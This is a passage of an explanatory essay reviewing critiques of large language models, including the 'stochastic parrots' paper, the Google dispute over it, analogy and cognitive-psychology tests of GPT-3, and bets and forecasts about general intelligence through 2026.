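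Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings, so these results don't describe the GPT-3 of 2020. They found that earlier versions did well on only some of the tasks.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on how often the alphabet appears in its training text. A puzzle can remove this advantage by changing the order of the letters. Suppose a new alphabet begins g, t, a, m, r. If gta changes to gtm, then tam should change to tar, because r now follows m. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), found that GPT-3 did badly with an artificial alphabet, and also when the letters in a string were further apart than usual, while people still did well.

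*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2025) found that later GPT models showed the same sharp fall on simple letter puzzles. On the digit grids, one of the two changes tested lowered the models' scores. On the stories, the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that an unfamiliar alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out how far apart letters are, and language models count badly. GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code for the counting, so the failures don't prove that the models couldn't identify the analogy. But people had to do the same counting without a computer, so Webb and colleagues' original claim that GPT-3 matched or surpassed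 people in most settings holds only for familiar material.

In 2020, Nostalgebraist asked for a "fake arithmetic" to separate learning from recall. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes similar tests, including addition in base nine, where 5 + 6 is written 12. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but usually did worse than on the ordinary versions. The models had learned procedures that were partly general and partly tied to the usual conditions.

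### GPT-3 as a psychologist's subject

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), tested GPT-3 with classic experiments on human judgement. It did as well as people or better on many problems presented as short stories, but small changes to the stories could make its answers much worse. This suggests it did well partly because famous problems appeared in its training text. GPT-3 also outscored people in a game of repeatedly choosing between options with uncertain rewards, though it showed no sign of deliberately trying the options it had least information about, as people do. It failed badly at a task that required reasoning about causes.

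*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) later tested GPT-3 for quirks of human thinking instead of right answers. People find it harder to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and GPT-3 showed a text-based version of this effect. It also associated small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. But it did not show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. A model with no hands or eyes can thus pick up some human habits from text, so sharing those habits is weak evidence that it thinks as people do.

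## March 2021: the "stochastic parrots" paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known criticism of language models from this period, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) surveyed other people's research and asked whether language models can be too big. They reported no test results of their own. Emily Bender had written the octopus paper with Koller the year before. Timnit Gebru had led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who is listed as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The other named author was Angelina McMillan-Major, of Bender's university.

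Most of the paper is about harm. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one automated search for a better network design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They object that web text represents some people far more than others. GPT-2's training pages, for example, came from links on Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men. They recommend collecting only as much text as researchers can afford to document. They also warn that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with posts from imaginary sympathisers. These problems would remain even if language models understood language, and a model that did might be more useful to extremists.

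Two other arguments in the paper do concern understanding, and so have some bearing on general intelligence, though Bender and colleagues make no forecast.

### Beating the tests

After Google released BERT in 2018, many researchers turned to measuring what it could do. About 26 per cent of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT. When larger models scored highly on the existing tests of language understanding, researchers wrote harder ones. Bender and colleagues doubted that this work brought machines closer to understanding language. Meanwhile, fewer people worked on methods that capture meaning, on small, well-documented datasets, or on languages with little available text.

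The argument depends on the premise that models pass these tests without understanding them. Bender and colleagues write that "no actual language understanding is taking place", and support this partly with experiments. Bender's slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022) attribute one of these to Niven and Kao. It used a test in which a program reads a claim and a reason for it, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. BERT scored 77 per cent, three points below people without training. But the right assumption contained words such as "not" more often than the wrong one. Niven and Kao added a copy of each question with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct and the word cues useless. BERT then did no better than guessing.

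This is strong evidence about BERT on that test and a good reason to suspect other high scores, but it can't show that no language model understands anything in any test. Later in 2021, DeepMind's Gopher did far better than chance on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande, where the answer options alone gave it almost no clue. Other shortcuts may have helped Gopher, but anyone who claims they did would have to identify them.

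Bender and colleagues' other support is Bender and Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, which does apply to every text-only model. Relying on it opens their case to all the objections to that argument, including GPT-3's correct sums. It also makes the tests irrelevant, because if a text-only model cannot understand, any test it passes must be one it can "cheat its way through", as Bender and colleagues put it, and no score could count against the premise.

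They add a more technical point from Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of language processing and information retrieval. In speech recognition, it is clear why a language model helps. The program looks for the words w that best explain a sound a:

best w = the w with the highest P(a | w) × P(w)

P(a | w) is the probability that those words would produce that sound. P(w), which the language model supplies, is the probability that anyone would say them. If a recording could be "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach", the language model favours the first. This works because the sound is a garbled version of the words, but a question is not a garbled version of its answer. For most other tasks, Spärck Jones argued, researchers must either treat the language model as a convenient tool that explains nothing, or assume that

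I(input; meaning | output) = 0

The claim that the input reveals nothing more about the meaning once someone has the output is false. In translation, for example, the English word "you" doesn't reveal whether the French original was the familiar "tu" or the formal "vous".

Spärck Jones was writing mainly about much simpler models, but her point still counts against anyone who treats a high score as a theory of language. It matters less to people who only want a system that works, or who define general intelligence by economic value, as Irpan did, because they can accept a model that is only a convenient tool.

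Whether the research effort was wasted also depends on what researchers could have done instead. Bender and colleagues mention "meaning capturing approaches" but don't name one that was doing better or would have done better with more money.

### Who supplies the coherence

The second argument is about how readers interpret text. When people talk, they have intentions, keep track of what they both know and form a picture of each other's thoughts. Readers likewise form a rough idea of who wrote a stranger's text and why. Bender and colleagues argue that readers can't help doing this with a language model's text too, although nobody meant anything by it, so the coherence they see is "in the eye of the beholder".

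The paper's example is a set of questions to GPT-3 about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary force. GPT-3 correctly named Dmitry Utkin as the group's leader and supplied a detailed military career for him. It also falsely said he was a member of the Russian parliament, yet the whole answer sounds researched.

The psychological part of this argument is well supported. In her slides, Bender cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who found in the 1960s that people confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their statements back into questions. The feeling of talking to somebody is therefore poor evidence that a system understands, and the excitement of July 2020 rested partly on that feeling.

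But readers can't supply all of a text's coherence. The people in OpenAI's news experiment could hardly tell GPT-3's articles from a journalist's, but they usually spotted articles by a deliberately bad model. Since the same readers brought the same habits to both, the difference must have come from the texts. Something in GPT-3 kept names, events and topics in order, if only for a few hundred words.

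Bender and colleagues also claim more than the psychology supports. They write that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and that it can't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument is reasonable for intent but much weaker for a model of the world, because a learner can sometimes work out the structure of something from its traces, as Bender had conceded in the online discussion of the octopus.

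### A sentence about mechanism

Bender and colleagues end this argument with their famous definition of a language model. They describe it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to the probabilities with which those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

This describes an older kind of language model quite well. An n-gram model counts how often short sequences of words occur, usually of five words or fewer, and uses the counts to predict the next word. Such a table soon runs out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are

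50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

possible sequences of five. Most are gibberish, but plenty of sensible ones will never have turned up in the training text. GPT-3 takes in much longer passages, and hardly any of them occur twice unless someone has copied them. The network therefore has to compute a prediction for a context it has never met, and "stitching together" doesn't explain how it does so.

The word "haphazardly" is also puzzling, because at temperature 0 no chance is involved. Bender and colleagues presumably mean that nothing in the process depends on what the words are about. That is an empirical claim about what happens inside the network, and they offer no direct evidence for it. They mention "BERTology", the young field that studied what such networks learn about the structure of language, but only as a source of interesting questions. Researchers later examined models' internal workings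 to test claims of this kind.

GPT-3's correct three-digit sums were already hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the definition, since OpenAI had found almost none of the test problems in the training data. Either GPT-3 was doing more than joining sequences it had seen, or "probabilistic information" about how symbols combine can include much of the procedure for adding. In the second case, the definition may be true, but it sets no limit on what a larger model could do.

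### The dispute at Google

The paper was famous before its final version was published. It began as a private Twitter exchange between Bender and Gebru and, according to Bender's slides, had seven authors, five of them at Google. They submitted it to a conference in October 2020, after Google had approved it internally. In late November, Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

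On 2 December Gebru announced that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email quoted by VentureBeat that she had threatened to leave unless the company met certain demands. "We accept and respect her decision to resign," he wrote. Gebru said that she had asked to discuss a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email account before she got back. Both said she had raised the possibility of leaving, but they disagreed on whether she had resigned.

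According to Columbia Journalism Review, Dean said that Google normally wanted two weeks to review a paper and got this one a day before the deadline. He said it "ignored too much relevant research", in particular recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) notes that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work, but described it as insufficient. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

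Mitchell began documenting what had happened to Gebru, and on 19 February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. NDTV reports that in the same week Google finished an internal investigation of Gebru's departure, and Dean announced a plan to clarify how the company approves research papers. When the paper appeared in March, Google still did not allow its employees to be named as authors, which is why Mitchell appeared under a pseudonym.

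Dean's published objections were about energy and bias. He did not dispute the claims about meaning, so the affair made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous without bringing the idea much scrutiny. Bender notes that the conference's main reviewers had finished their reviews before the story broke, so the publicity can't have influenced them.

### What critics made of the parrot

Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli researcher in language processing, endorsed most of the paper but thought it was wrong to target model size. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) pointed out that small models can also learn from bad text, waste energy and reproduce prejudice. Gebru replied that she counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a lot of text doesn't guarantee quality or diversity, not that it does harm. One commenter objected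 that size does matter, because a model with a hundred parameters would be far easier to understand than GPT-3.

Goldberg's point is a particular problem for the claims about meaning. If models lack meaning because their training data contain only form, then they lack it at every size. Making them bigger can't fix this, and can make it worse only by making the output more convincing.

He also complained that the paper takes an unacknowledged political position. He suggested that a model of English should include slurs, since people use them and a program can't detect them if it was trained on text without them. Several readers replied that the paper only lists possible harms from publishing such output, and sets no rule about what a model may contain.

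The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Tyson recalls in *LLM?* that Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The joke can mean that people only predict words, or that predicting words well may be enough for intelligence. Neither claim follows from the fact that people and language models both produce one word after another.

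In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender answered that Altman was belittling people to make bigger claims for his systems. She argued that people always encounter a language's forms together with some idea of what the speaker means, whereas a language model receives only sequences of letters. People and language models do differ in how they learn, but this doesn't settle what either has learned by the end.

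### Bender's clarifications

In the same interview, Bender said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, fits better than the noun, since real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so a model's output need not match any text in its training data. Bender thinks it is fair to say that a language model has no thoughts of its own, but dehumanising to say the same of a person. By the time of the interview, the phrase was a common insult, and the American Dialect Society had chosen it as its AI-related word of 2023.

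Her explanation of "stochastic" answers the objection that language models write new sentences, but it also makes the phrase less informative. If parroting includes any text a model can generate from learned probabilities, it includes GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove. A parrot in this sense may have no thoughts, but nobody can infer from the description what it will be unable to do.

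Bender also said that when a model's output is true, this is "by chance". Taken literally, that can't be right, because GPT-3 correctly answered most of the questions in TriviaQA, too many names and dates to get by guessing. Julian Michael made a defensible version of the point, that predicting text does not in itself reward truth, and the results on TruthfulQA support it well.

She also recalled that the authors had felt they were on "thin ice" in late 2020. Most language models were then parts of larger systems, doing jobs such as choosing between possible transcriptions of a recording, and few people used them to write text for others to read. The authors worried that if this use became common, readers would assume that a person meant the words. That warning has held up far better than the definition, and it doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

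Critics still complain that the phrase covers too much. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that people use it for several different claims, so refuting one doesn't refute the slogan. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, accepts many of the paper's ethical concerns but calls its claim about meaning either irrelevant or wrong. Both criticisms seem fair. Whether anyone is accountable for a text, whether there is intent behind it and whether there is any representation of its subject are separate questions, and evidence about one is of little use in answering the others.

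### Bender and Gebru since 2025

Bender has not softened her position. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes her 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. That year she and the sociologist Alex Hanna also published *The AI Con*, a book on how to fight the technology industry's hype. By August 2026, Bender (2026) was recommending "firm 'AI' resistance" over what she called an untenable middle ground.

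Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, focuses on companies. In October 2026 she told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that companies should not use talk of models running out of control to escape responsibility. A month later she discussed the industry's claims about superintelligence on a podcast and said the huge data centres then under construction were not really necessary, according to Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026).

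Bender now extends her objection to the vocabulary people use for these systems. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe what people build and use a system for, and to avoid words that credit it with thought. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It began in the 1950s as a label to attract funding for a summer project, and people now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or transcribe speech.

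If "artificial intelligence" names nothing coherent, asking when general intelligence will arrive makes little sense, and Bender doesn't need to say that it is far off. But Irpan's definition refers to paid work and ARC Prize's refers to how quickly people learn new skills, and both definitions can be checked to some extent without deciding whether "intelligence" is the right word. Rejecting the term is no reason to expect machines to fail to meet either definition.

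## 2021 to 2026: from GPT-3's weaknesses to forecasts about general intelligence

Most critics of GPT-3 did not say when they expected general intelligence. Bender and Koller argued about what a model can learn from text, and LeCun about which methods would work. Marcus and Davis doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards general intelligence, but they gave no date either. Even so, a model's failure to keep track of who has left a party can lead readers to infer that general intelligence is decades away.

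Marcus drew the inference openly in May 2022, the day after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he argued that deep learning handles common situations well, where there is plenty of data, but handles rare ones badly. He thought the field would need many more techniques, and that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent them and get them out of the laboratory. A few days later, Marcus (2022) and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa wrote in Fortune that Musk had misled the public about "how far we still have to go".

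An argument like this makes four claims: current systems lack some ability, general intelligence needs it, larger versions of the same systems won't acquire it, and nobody will soon find another way to supply it. GPT-3's mistakes are direct evidence only for the first claim. If each claim is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, chance of holding. If the argument fails, general intelligence could still be far off for some other reason.

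### What one model's failures are worth

Suppose that in 2020 someone gives general intelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years. GPT-3 then fails a set of common-sense questions. If general intelligence is further away than that, such failures are certain. But a system built 10 or 15 years too early would very probably fail as well, say with a probability of 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

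P(near | failures) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 18%

The failures lower the estimate by less than two percentage points, because nearly everyone should have expected them. If GPT-3 had passed, the estimate would have risen to 100 per cent, since in this example no system passes when general intelligence is far off.

The result depends on what "near" means. If it means within a year, a system that close should fail much less often. If the probability of such failures is 30 per cent instead of 90, seeing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 7 per cent. GPT-3's mistakes were therefore good evidence against the suggestion of a Marginal Revolution reader, who imagined textbooks dating "preliminary AGI" to 2020 or 2021, but poor evidence against Irpan's forecast of a 10 per cent chance by 2035.

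A longer list of mistakes adds less evidence than it seems to, because one model's failures are not independent. Anyone who has seen GPT-3 lose track of George will not be surprised when it also mishandles a dining table. Ten independent failures, each with a probability of 90 per cent, would lower the estimate to 8 per cent, but ten related failures should lower it by less.

The rate of change between models is more informative. If a large gain on a set of questions fixed in advance has a 60 per cent chance when general intelligence is near and a 20 per cent chance when it is far off, seeing that gain in the next model raises the estimated probability that it is near from 20 to 43 per cent. Not seeing it lowers the estimate to 11 per cent. Greenblatt (2025) reasoned in this way in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures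 the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Historically this length had doubled about every 210 days. In 2025 it was doubling every 135 days, so it was growing about 6.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Greenblatt had thought an even faster jump quite possible, so its absence was evidence that general intelligence was further off.

A proof that a method cannot work would also matter, to the extent that people were counting on that method. If 15 of the original 20 percentage points came from the possibility that predicting text alone is enough, a proof that it isn't would leave 5 of the remaining 85 points, or about 6 per cent. Bender and Koller came closest to offering such a proof, but they exempted systems that also learn from images or other signals, and other people disputed their premises.

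Gwern drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3's failures. The model used a 2018 design, and its training text would have fitted on a laptop. Gwern thought this showed how much developers could still improve, and that the question was "whether there is any way which it might work". But a long list of possible improvements is not evidence that they will succeed. Gwern's better evidence was that the gains had continued at the expected pace in a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

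### Mitchell on first steps

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) warned against counting every advance as progress towards general intelligence. She began with the field's history of failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, in what researchers call AI winters. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

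Mitchell blamed overconfidence partly on four fallacies. The most relevant to GPT-3 is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. People who commit it assume that the field has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since the first programs, so any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. LeCun made the same point with his example of high-altitude aeroplanes. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3.

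Deep Blue is a real example of the mistake, but the monkey comparison only works for someone who already knows that climbing is the wrong method. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many monkeys climb, yet it was a step towards the Moon. An observer who compared only heights could not have known which was on the right track. GPT-3 was also less narrow than Deep Blue, since the same model attempted dozens of different tasks. Mitchell's argument removes a reason to expect general intelligence soon without giving a reason to expect it late.

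Another fallacy is to assume that what people find easy is easy for machines. Mitchell argues that people do many things without effort because evolution has had so long to perfect them, whereas hard mathematics and chess have turned out to be relatively easy for computers. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this argument better than they fit most sceptical accounts. But she also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models were doing that fluently less than two years later. Her principle explains why some tasks that are easy for people stay hard for machines, but it can't be used to predict which ones.

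Mitchell also warned against what the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in 1976, called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records another example from one of Mitchell's talks. People naturally say that a program that extracts information from a text is "reading", and then assume it does roughly what a human reader does. The names of tests can mislead in the same way. Machines had beaten people on a reading comprehension test without having anything like a general ability to comprehend text.

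The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cited evidence that human concepts depend on the body, and argued that nobody has shown that intelligence can be separated from emotions and social life. This evidence is about people, though, and machine intelligence might not depend on the same things.

Mitchell gave no date for general intelligence. She expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue, but the boom of 2021 was still going in late 2026. The failed predictions she describes are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because they would have come before general intelligence whether it arrived soon or much later.

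### Nostalgebraist's middle position

Nostalgebraist, who had criticised both Marcus and Davis's grading and OpenAI's claims about few-shot learning, thought that nearly everyone was either too impressed by larger models or not impressed enough. Nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Developers can keep reducing prediction error by adding computing power and text.
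2. They may be able to continue until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that got that far would have a large share of all human abilities, because it could continue anything from an advanced mathematics textbook to a debate between economists.
4. Error falls fast enough for each affordable increase in size to make models noticeably smarter.

He accepted everything except the last step. A noticeable improvement will arrive soon if it takes ten times as much computing power, but never if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, even if the other steps are true. The main evidence for the last step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he thought people had measured this badly.

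Prompting can greatly understate what a language model is able to do, as Michael had pointed out about GPT-2. A researcher testing whether a mouse can learn a maze puts food at the end, but a prompt gives a model no such incentive. The same problem can also exaggerate the gains from size. Suppose a small model recognises what a prompt is asking 40 per cent of the time and then answers correctly half the time, for a score of 20 per cent. A larger model recognises the task 90 per cent of the time and then answers correctly 55 per cent of the time, for a score of about 50 per cent. The larger model's score is more than double, although its ability to do the task is only a tenth better.

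He had two pieces of evidence that this mattered. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did about as well as a version of BERT 500 times smaller that had received further training on each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than its prompts revealed, or the extra size had added surprisingly little. Another pseudonymous researcher, Janus, tried French translation and found that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. GPT-3 seemed to be a competent translator already, with the examples only showing it what the user wanted.

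Nostalgebraist had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes, and his impression was that larger models made the same senseless mistakes less often. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, after which the summary becomes a cheerful film review. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes "a little less often". He expected larger models to be very useful but "banal". They would automate routine writing and might one day become parts of a general intelligence, but they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, of which "little will come".

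He published the essay unfinished in November 2021, four months after writing it, and no longer endorsed all of it. He had claimed that abilities almost always improve gradually with model size, but early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He had also missed a paper from March showing that GPT-type models did much better when their prompts were tuned automatically.

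The forecast about reasoning was wrong about later language models, though those were not simply larger copies of GPT-3. Developers trained them with rewards for right answers, which comes close to putting food at the end of the maze. If prompts hid as much ability as Nostalgebraist believed, there was reason to expect such training to work well, but he did not draw that conclusion.

### Do the trends measure what is missing?

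Sceptics can reasonably reply to anyone who argues from rising scores that the scores may not measure the missing ability. If models improve on a test because they learn its shortcuts, or because developers train them for that kind of test, scores would rise whether or not general intelligence was near. By Bayes' rule, the rise should then not change anyone's estimate of how near it is.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a title that plays on the 2021 phrase. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result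 amazing but compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The models had also relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and nothing similar exists for medicine or business.

Marcus had been less sure six weeks earlier, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. His uncertainty seems right for a single announcement.

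The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and learn unfamiliar games. Sceptics face a further problem even if progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI itself. If enough of that work is testable, AI could speed up the search for whatever it still lacks.

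### Forecasts with dates

A few sceptics who say that existing tests measure the wrong things have proposed a better test and set a date. The economist Robin Hanson bet that the GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, records that he lost.

Marcus has offered several bets. The 2022 letter proposed a $100,000 bet with Musk, and other backers soon raised it to $500,000. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and another backer raised the sum to $10 million, as *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* and its sequel *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* describe. Musk did not respond. That December, Marcus did agree on a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently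 left OpenAI. Brundage took the optimistic side.

| Made | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hanson: GPT models will earn under $1 billion before 2025 | Wrong |
| 2022 | Marcus: in 2029, no AI system will manage three of five set tasks | Open |
| 2024 | Marcus: no AI will be smarter than every person by the end of 2025 | Right |
| 2024 | Chollet: a language model is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC within a year | Wrong |
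| 2024 | Marcus: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

The five tasks from 2022 are to explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions, and convert published proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus specified in 2024 that a single system must do three of them.

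AI has come closest to meeting Marcus's terms on proofs. Writing 17.4 million lines of Lean is strong evidence of the skill, although the task covers arbitrary proofs from the literature. The difficulty with the code task is the requirement that AI perform it "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of certain software tasks that take a person years, provided the results are easy to check. For 90 per cent reliability, it put the limit at tasks that take more like hours or days. If AI completes the code task by 2029, Musk's side would need only one more, and the novel task looks easier than the kitchen task.

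Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list leaves out cooking and adds, among others, learning a new video game within hours and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Ordinary adults or experts can do six of the ten. Even if AI manages all six, Brundage needs two of the remaining four: formalising proofs, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If proofs are one of the two, AI still has to write a great book or screenplay or make a great discovery with little or no human help. Alpöge's months of guidance would probably disqualify the Riemann proof. Brundage would pay $20,000 if he lost, and Marcus would pay $2,000. Those odds normally make sense only for someone at least 91 per cent sure of winning, and at present they look too generous to Marcus.

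Sceptics were not alone in expecting slower progress. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 2.3 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that AI reached that level in July 2025. That November, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, so the forecast event came within about a year. A 60 per cent chance spread evenly over the 15 years would have been about 4 per cent a year.

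Optimists have a poor record too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four were too optimistic, including Musk's for 2025 and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most prominent claims, so the sample is small and unfair to cautious optimists.

### Estimates in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median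 date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

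| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Expert panel, April–May | Better than most professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Other estimates fall in between. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a February forecast in which Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Doubt about language models no longer implies a late date, since Chollet, who has such doubts, estimated in 2025 that AGI would arrive around 2030.

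Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on one measurement of the rate of change, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 per cent. They could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong, and warned that their hurried calculations might contain errors.

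The AI Futures Project's views have changed quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward one member's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, one report from METR overturned the forecast. Given how much the group has revised its views, it could revise them back.

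But the expert panel seems slow to notice change. In the same survey, experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Its question about AGI requires most panellists to agree that AGI exists, which could take longer than building it.

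The short forecast will be much easier to check. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will probably have been wrong. But if companies have deliberately slowed down, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

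## 2022 to 2026: the old failures tried on newer models

Marcus and Davis had published their prompts, so anyone could try them on a later model. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried the six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in their article on an updated version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. He counted four right answers. The thirsty drinker now took a sip to see whether grape juice had ruined the cranberry juice, and the dinner host took the legs off the table. Alexander gave half a point for the lawyer, because the answer still had him wear a bathing suit to court but added that this was not normal court attire.

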